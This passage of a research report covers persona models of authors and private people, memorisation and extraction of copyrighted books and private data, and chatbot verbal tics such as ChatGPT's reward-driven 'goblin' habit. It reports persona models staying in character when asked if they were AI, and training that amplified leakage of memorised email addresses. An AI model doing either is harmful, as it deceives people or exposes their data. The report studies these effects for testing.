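where p is the probability of choosing the model. A value of 0.74 gives (0.74 / 0.26)², or about 8.1. The table converts all the ratios to probabilities.

| Judges and question | Model with a prompt only | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
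| Other readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preferences on both questions. Before fine-tuning, the other readers had no clear preference on style but already liked the models' writing better.

The comparison was not entirely even. The fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 passages. GPT-4o corrected grammar, inconsistencies and awkward phrases in the fine-tuned models' passages before anyone judged them. The 4,320 judgements in the second part covered only 30 passages by the models, one for each author.

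Some of the improvement probably came from losing a chatbot's usual manner. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés accounted for part of the trained writers' dislike of detectable passages before fine-tuning, but had no clear effect afterwards. However, the human passages did not have a chatbot's manner either, and judges still usually found the fine-tuned models closer to the author's style. The models must also have picked up something more specific to each author, which could be a style or copied text.

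To guard against copying, the researchers kept the original passages out of the fine-tuning data and measured how much the models' versions overlapped with them. The ROUGE-L scores were between 0.16 and 0.23, close to the 0.18 that unrelated books scored in the tests of *Apertus*. If a model reproduced snippets of the author's text, the researchers generated a new passage and checked it by hand. Copying is therefore an unlikely explanation for the judges' preferences, but the filtered passages cannot show how often the models copy without filtering.

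Shared wording can also come from the prompt. In a passage imitating Colson Whitehead, the fine-tuned model used the phrase "murder, theft, and cruelty", which is in Whitehead's original. One of the human writers used it too, so the description given to the model and the writers probably contained it. A tester should exclude phrases found in the prompt before counting matches.

The number of books had little effect on the judges' preferences. One author had two books in the fine-tuning data, while Haruki Murakami had 22. But the models for Murakami and three other authors with long or numerous books were trained for one epoch and the rest for three, which reduced the difference in total training. The experiment also used just one passage per author, so it could have missed a modest effect. Even two books usually contain at least 100,000 words, ten times as many as Nora's log, so the result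 does not show how little text would be enough for her.

### Copying from books outside the fine-tuning set

A model can also copy text it learned in pretraining. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 would reproduce 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They fine-tuned the models on other books and included none of the test books' text in the prompts.

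Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's output matched an average of 7.4% of a book's words, and no match was longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the models reproduced as much as 85% to 90% of some books, with single matches of more than 460 words.

Models fine-tuned only on Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, which they could only have learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had a similar effect in a test on one book. Fine-tuning on computer-generated stories produced almost no long matches with the test books. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on real books makes text stored during pretraining accessible again.

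They could follow this process in the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1, because its developer had released both the pretrained version and the version trained as an assistant. The pretrained version's matches covered about 92% of a book. Training as an assistant reduced this to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The assistant version had evidently kept much of the text, even though it rarely reproduced it.

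The coverage percentages need careful interpretation because they count every match of at least five words in any of 100 attempts per passage. In the tests on unrelated authors, average coverage was 48.5%, but about three quarters of this came from matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% of it, or about 2.7% of the words in an average book, came from matches of at least 50 words. A few popular books were far above this average. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's children's novel *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words.

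Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on authors' books but found little copying. The two findings can both be right, because Chakrabarty's team used one passage per author and replaced any that contained copied snippets, while Liu and colleagues combined the matches from many attempts. In 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, the text came from a different part of the book than the one requested, so a comparison with the requested passage alone would miss them.

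A search of the fine-tuning data can therefore miss text that a model has copied from elsewhere. If a model fine-tuned on Murakami writes 50 words from a novel by Margaret Atwood, a search of Murakami's books will find no match, and all 50 words will count as new. Searching web text can also miss copying. Liu and colleagues searched two collections of web text, totalling more than eight trillion tokens, for the longest matches from each book, and about 61% of those passages did not appear verbatim. The Dennett study was less exposed to this problem than most because Turnitin compared the answers with other texts as well as Dennett's works.

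Nora's messages are private, so they are unlikely to be in her model's pretraining data. But the model could answer the beehive question with a joke from a well-known sitcom. Since the joke is not in her log, a copying test would count it as new wording, and a friend who did not know the sitcom might take it for Nora's own wit. A tester can search other sources, especially popular ones, for any unusually polished line. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the models reproduced more of the books that had more ratings on the website Goodreads.

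The usual control, asking the model to complete the same joke before fine-tuning, can also fail if that model was already an assistant. Even if the assistant can't complete the joke, the fine-tuned model may still not have learned it from Nora, because the assistant could have memorised it without readily producing it. The pretrained model it was built from is a better control when the developer has released it.

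In all of these tests, the models were asked for passages from particular books, so the results do not show how often a fine-tuned model would insert someone else's text into ordinary writing or chat.

### Models of private people's chats

Shi and colleagues ran the best documented test of models that imitate private people in conversation. They built models of 12 people, and 114 acquaintances took part in more than 1,000 conversations. They tested fine-tuned Llama models and three larger models that received a sample of the person's chats in the prompt.

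| Conversation partner | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama, 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama, 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama, full history, no memory system | 42% |
| Llama, full history, with memory system | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

All the other models in the table also had the memory system, which looked up facts about the person. With the full history, the memory system's effect on the pass rate was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement from 500 examples to the full history was much larger than the margin of error. This differs from the flat result for famous authors, perhaps because even the longest message histories contained less text than an author's books, or because conversation requires more than a recognisable prose style.

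The prompted models were usually recognisable because they were too polished and enthusiastic, though they were from 2024 and newer ones may do better. The fine-tuned models sometimes changed the subject or reversed an opinion for no reason. Shi and colleagues think this came from training on messages about events outside the conversation. They also noticed that full fine-tuning caused more random changes of subject than low-rank fine-tuning.

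A model that recites old messages would make this kind of mistake. If Nora once interrupted a chat about dinner to announce that her train had been cancelled, her model might do the same in a conversation about bees. But the models could also have learned that people change the subject suddenly, and done so in new words. The experiment did not test for copying, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

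*CloneBot* (2021), an earlier project, offers only anecdotal evidence. It describes older models fine-tuned on personal chat histories and transcribed telephone conversations. Its developers observed that the models picked up personal styles and "stuck close to the conversations in the fine-tuning dataset", which they considered a good sign because the models did not produce random text from pretraining. The same behaviour could be parroting, and their discussion gives no rate of copying that would show whether it was.

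One person's messages alone may not contain every part of their conversational style. In their messaging study, Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one speaker made a model more like that person in emotion, empathy and reflectiveness, but not in intimacy. They suggest that intimacy develops between two people. If so, Nora's model could learn how she teases and still not sound close to a particular friend.

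A model needs much less data to learn a general conversational tone than to learn a particular person's style. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, taught a Llama model with only one billion weights to answer in a natural tone suitable for speech. They used synthetic training examples made from Wikipedia. Even with 100 examples, a high percentage of the model's replies were conversational, and fine-tuning worked better than giving instructions in the prompt. The model changed its tone while keeping the meaning of its answers similar. However, this was a single tone that suits many speakers. A hundred of Nora's replies would contain about two uses of "bold strategy", too few for a model to learn when she uses it.

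### What human judges can and cannot detect

Ordinary readers are poor at recognising model-written text from its style. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people distinguished GPT-3's stories, news articles and recipes from human ones with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Training the participants raised their accuracy to 57% at most. The Dennett study showed that expertise helps, but its experts did not do detectably better than the blog readers, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy.

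People who know the person can use other clues. In the study by Shi and colleagues, acquaintances who often texted the person were better at identifying the models than close friends and siblings who rarely did. The most reliable method was to ask about something current, such as a recent football match or the weather where the person was. Asking whether the other party was an AI did not work, because the models stayed in character. Most of the successful questions tested knowledge, so a model that fails them may still have learned the person's style well.

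The acquaintances also made the opposite mistake, taking the real person for an AI in 29% of their conversations with that person. If they had talked to the real person and the best model equally often, their average accuracy would have been about 63%. A model's pass rate of 44% is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the real person.

Copying is even harder for human judges to detect, because they have to remember the original line to recognise it. Few of Dennett's experts could remember two million words. Nora's friends have a better chance, but only with messages she sent to them.

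A tester can measure this problem by adding Nora's old replies to the test. Under the question about the beehive, friends might see a new reply from Nora, one from the model and her old line about selling the van in March. If they accept old lines as often as her new replies, the tester cannot tell from their judgements whether the model is writing in her style or repeating lines from her log.

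## Repeated words and phrases in deployed chatbots

Anyone who uses a chatbot every day can notice a word it repeats, whereas few people can recognise a line copied from its training data. Complaints about repeated words spread quickly because commercial chatbots have so many users. The causes of the repetition are harder to find, but in one case the developer traced a word through its own training process and published the results.

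### ChatGPT's goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company then began checking for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming, since a rare word can become 2.75 times as common and still be rare.

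The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, and OpenAI found that one called "Nerdy", whose system prompt described a playful, wise mentor, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

A playful prompt could explain some odd metaphors, but not why they became more common from one version to the next. OpenAI therefore compared replies the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, checking whether those that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher than those that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the replies with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half.

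The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training the rate of mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. This is consistent with mentions being concentrated in Nerdy replies because, for example, rises from 1% to 5% and from 0.01% to 0.05% are both fivefold.

The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread, but other changes during training could have raised both rates. In the controlled experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model that learned a goblin habit under a playful mentor's prompt showed it mostly under that prompt. Something else in OpenAI's process may therefore have helped the habit spread. A likely candidate is the reuse of the model's replies as training data, which is part of OpenAI's own explanation.

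### How the loop works

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards replies with a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded replies happen to contain "goblin".
3. The model starts to produce the word more often.
4. Developers use some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on these examples makes the word more probable still.

A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data supported the fourth step. It found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics too. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

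The second step matters because a reward is usually one score for a whole reply. Training then makes everything in a high-scoring reply more probable, including words that didn't contribute to the score. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found a similar effect with false statements. They trained six open models on knowledge questions and rewarded only the final answer, although the reasoning before a correct answer often contained false statements. The models' tendency to choose those statements in a later multiple-choice test rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set.

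Even when a model had retracted a false statement in its reasoning, training reinforced the statement about as strongly. The effect was largest for hard questions, possibly because of how the training method scores replies. It compares each reply with the model's other replies to the same question. If a share s of them are correct, a correct reply gets a weight of

√((1 − s) / s)

The weight is 2.65 when one of eight replies is correct and 0.38 when seven are. A false statement in a rare correct reply therefore gets about seven times as much weight as one in a common correct reply. The multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often the models would make these statements unprompted in conversation.

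The same process could exaggerate one of Nora's phrases. Suppose a company gives her fine-tuned model further reinforcement learning, using a classifier that separates Nora from other people as the reward. As calculated earlier, "bold strategy" adds about 5.3 to the evidence that Nora wrote a reply. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the reward depends only on whether the phrase appears, the best result under this penalty is

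new odds = old odds × e^(d/α)

The odds are the probability that a reply contains the phrase divided by the probability that it doesn't. The phrase's reward advantage is d, and the penalty's strength is α. With α = 2, the phrase rises from 2% of replies to about 22%.

If the company then fine-tunes a new model on those replies and repeats the process, the second round starts at 22% and ends at about 80%. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it measures the distance from the new starting point, which has already moved away from Nora.

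### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training examples that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This happened although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding tool.

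The instruction suppresses the word but leaves the tendency to use it in the weights. OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to delete the instruction and have the model mention goblins again. Filtering the training data changes what future models learn, but it can also remove good uses of a word, such as "goblin" in a question about a fantasy game. With Nora's model, it would make sense to filter the generated replies until "bold strategy" appears in 2% of them, and to leave her original log unchanged.

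### New sentences with an overused word

A search for copied lines would probably miss the model's use of the word "goblin", because the model was putting it into new metaphors and a single shared word is far too short to count as a match. The model had learned something general about playful writing and could apply it to new subjects, so it was not just parroting, even though the word also appeared many times in later fine-tuning data.

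However, the model had not learned the style well. It gave too much probability to a few of the many comparisons a playful writer could make, and it used them even when nobody had asked for a playful mentor.

The goblins were therefore a verbal tic as Wu and colleagues define it. To measure tics, their review asks for a matched baseline, meaning text with a similar purpose and audience. They propose two measures:

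I = replies containing the pattern / all replies

U = replies where the pattern is unnecessary or inappropriate / all replies

If 30 of 1,000 replies mention goblins and 10 of those are about a fantasy game, then I, the share of replies that mention goblins, is 3%, and U, the share that mention them when the topic doesn't call for it, is 2%. I can be estimated with a word search, but people have to judge U, and Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how often those judges agree. They also recommend finding suspicious phrases in one sample and measuring them in another, because chance probably inflates the rate of the most striking phrase in the sample where it was found.

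Nora's model can be compared with her own replies, but no real person corresponds to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI compared later versions with earlier ones, which can show that a word is becoming more common but not how common it should be. A tester could ask people to write playful answers to the same questions, then count the mentions of creatures in their answers.

### Which lines survive reinforcement learning

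A model is more likely to memorise a whole line in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning, where it writes its own replies and has no fixed reply to memorise.

In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) tested for memorisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a separate reward model learns which replies people prefer, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. The researchers used artificial Python programs and a model with 1.8 billion weights. They counted an example as memorised if the model completed it almost exactly and a control model did not.

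| Use of the examples | Share memorised |
|---|---|
| Direct supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% |
| Prompts in reinforcement learning, after 70 epochs | Under 0.5% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model had memorised 319 complete examples. It retained 43% to 47% of them after reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract says that most memorised examples persist, which slightly overstates this result. In another test, the fine-tuned model reproduced made-up private file paths in 54.8% of completions. That rate stayed the same after reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for change, but fell to 12.6% with a weak one.

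Memorisation also depends on how training uses people's preferences. When Pappu and colleagues trained models directly on the preference examples, using a method related to DPO, the models memorised 18% to 20% of the complete examples. If friends rate replies from Nora's model, training a reward model on the ratings should therefore carry less risk than training directly on the rated replies. Most of this evidence comes from code, although memorisation of the prompts also stayed below 1% in further tests that included ordinary language.

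*Extracting alignment data in open models* examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on mathematics questions with reinforcement learning. Given only the standard opening of a prompt, the model reproduced some of the training questions word for word. Training had raised the probability of some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. The researchers called this surprising and could not identify the mechanism. The training set contained more than 140,000 questions, so the model could copy some of them exactly and still have a low overall rate of copying.

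Reinforcement learning can also make previously memorised text easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained models on facts that contained no personal information. DeepSeek-V3.1's score for reproducing memorised email addresses rose from 0.155 to 0.370 after this training. Nora's van line could therefore become easier to extract after a later round of training that never used her log. The researchers asked the models for the addresses, so the results don't show how often memorised addresses would appear in ordinary chat.

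### Explaining "delve"

Other overused words are harder to trace because outsiders don't have OpenAI's training data or reward scores. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) analysed 26.7 million scientific abstracts and found 50 words whose use had risen sharply since 2020 without an obvious explanation in science or world events. When writing abstracts, ChatGPT-3.5 also overused 21 of these words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore".

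The model may have learned these words from its pretraining text. OpenAI has not published that text, so Juzek and Ward checked scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia. The words were much rarer there than in ChatGPT's abstracts. Another theory is that "delve" is more common in the English spoken by the people who rate replies, for example in Nigeria. Samples of several varieties of English did not support this, but most contained only about a million words.

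The researchers also compared two versions of Llama 2. The pretrained version predicted human and ChatGPT abstracts about equally well, while the chat version predicted ChatGPT's better. This suggests that fine-tuning or RLHF leads to the overuse of the 21 words, but the abstracts also differed in many other ways. A first experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because people seemed to have become wary of "delve".

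Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, returned to the question by comparing the pretrained and assistant versions of a newer Llama model. Each version continued nearly 10,000 abstracts. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the pretrained version to 124.9 in the assistant version. "Nuanced" had the largest percentage increase, at more than 8,000%, but the pretrained version had used it only once or twice. The assistant version had also received other training, including supervised fine-tuning on instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human preferences.

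The researchers then tested these preferences directly. People from countries such as Kenya and the Philippines, where AI companies often recruit raters, compared pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words the assistant overused, and the other had few. In 4,039 judgements, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. This preference is small but statistically significant, although other differences between the abstracts could have contributed.

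Training can turn a small preference into a large effect. A typical reward model would represent a 52.4% preference as a score difference of ln(52.4 / 47.6), or about 0.1. With a penalty strength of 0.05, the odds of the preferred wording increase about sevenfold under the earlier formula. However, the experiment did not involve training a model on these judgements, so it shows that the preference exists but not that it caused the overuse.

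### Explaining "not X but Y"

Some tics are patterns rather than words. A chatbot might tell Nora's friend, "This isn't a beehive. It's a new way of life." *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studies this pattern, named after the classical figure of speech in which speakers correct themselves, often to say something stronger. Boggia measured it in three Claude models and in human texts from seven genres. The table shows four of the genres.

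| Genre | Human uses per 10,000 words | Model uses per 10,000 words | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic text | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |

The models used the pattern about as often as people did in essays, far more often in speeches, and less often in informal answers, the genre closest to chat. A matched baseline is necessary because a single average for all genres would hide these differences.

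But the evidence is weak. Even if there were no real differences, seven tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.05 or lower about 30% of the time, and Boggia did not correct for this. The models' informal answers filled only 21 short passages, so their rate is probably based on one or two sentences. Most of the human speeches were at least a century old.

Counting errors could matter even more. In a separate Italian test, 82% of the program's detections in model-written text were correct, but only 17% were correct in human text, where it often flagged an ordinary "but". If the English program made similar errors, removing the false detections would nearly close the gap in informal answers, leaving rates of about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for the models, but would widen the gap in speeches.

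Boggia suggests three causes of exaggerated phrases: pretraining text contains a lot of advertising, raters may prefer confident phrasing, and a model that writes from left to right cannot go back and delete an exaggeration. His measurements don't test any of them. The table compares these explanations with those for the other tics.

| Pattern | Proposed cause | Evidence | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
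| "Goblin" | Reward for a playful personality | Reward scores and rates during training | Reward preference tested, full loop inferred |
| "Delve" and similar words | Pretraining text | Much lower rates in comparable texts | Tested indirectly, not supported |
| "Delve" and similar words | Raters' preferences | Comparison of Llama versions and a rating experiment | Preference tested, effect on training inferred |
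| "Not X but Y" | Advertising in pretraining text | No measurement | Inferred |
| "Not X but Y" | Raters' preferences | Analogy with "delve" | Inferred |
| "Not X but Y" | Writing from left to right | Argument from how models generate text | Inferred |

A verbal tic can be reduced without knowing its cause. In Italian, a one-line instruction cut the "not X but Y" pattern by half to nearly three quarters. Low-rank fine-tuning removed almost all of it, and weakening the low-rank update raised the rate back to the human level.

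### What observation from outside can show

Counting words in a deployed chatbot's replies can show how common a habit is, whether it grows between versions and which settings bring it out. Users' complaints can suggest what to measure, but they are less informative because nobody knows how many replies the users read without noticing anything odd. Several complaints in one discussion may also come from people who started looking for a phrase after reading the first post.

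Even accurate counts can be misleading when the service changes. Replies from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality contained two thirds of the mentions of "goblin". If Nerdy users had switched to a personality that used the word at the average rate for the rest of ChatGPT, total mentions would have fallen by about 66% without any change to the model. A hidden instruction like the one in Codex can also make a habit seem to disappear. In September 2026, according to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi replaced one of its models without changing the name developers use to access it. Testers therefore need to record the date and settings as well as the model's name.

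Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by sending the same messages to each model version under each personality. This could have shown that mentions of goblins were concentrated in Nerdy replies and also increasing elsewhere, but not whether the reward, the fine-tuning data or the system prompt was responsible. OpenAI needed its reward scores and training data to investigate the cause, and outsiders cannot check its figures without the same access.

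Someone who trains a model of Nora has that access. If "bold strategy" becomes too frequent, they can count the phrase in the log, in the highest-rewarded replies and in any generated replies used for fine-tuning. They can then train another version without the suspected reward and see whether the rate returns to 2%.
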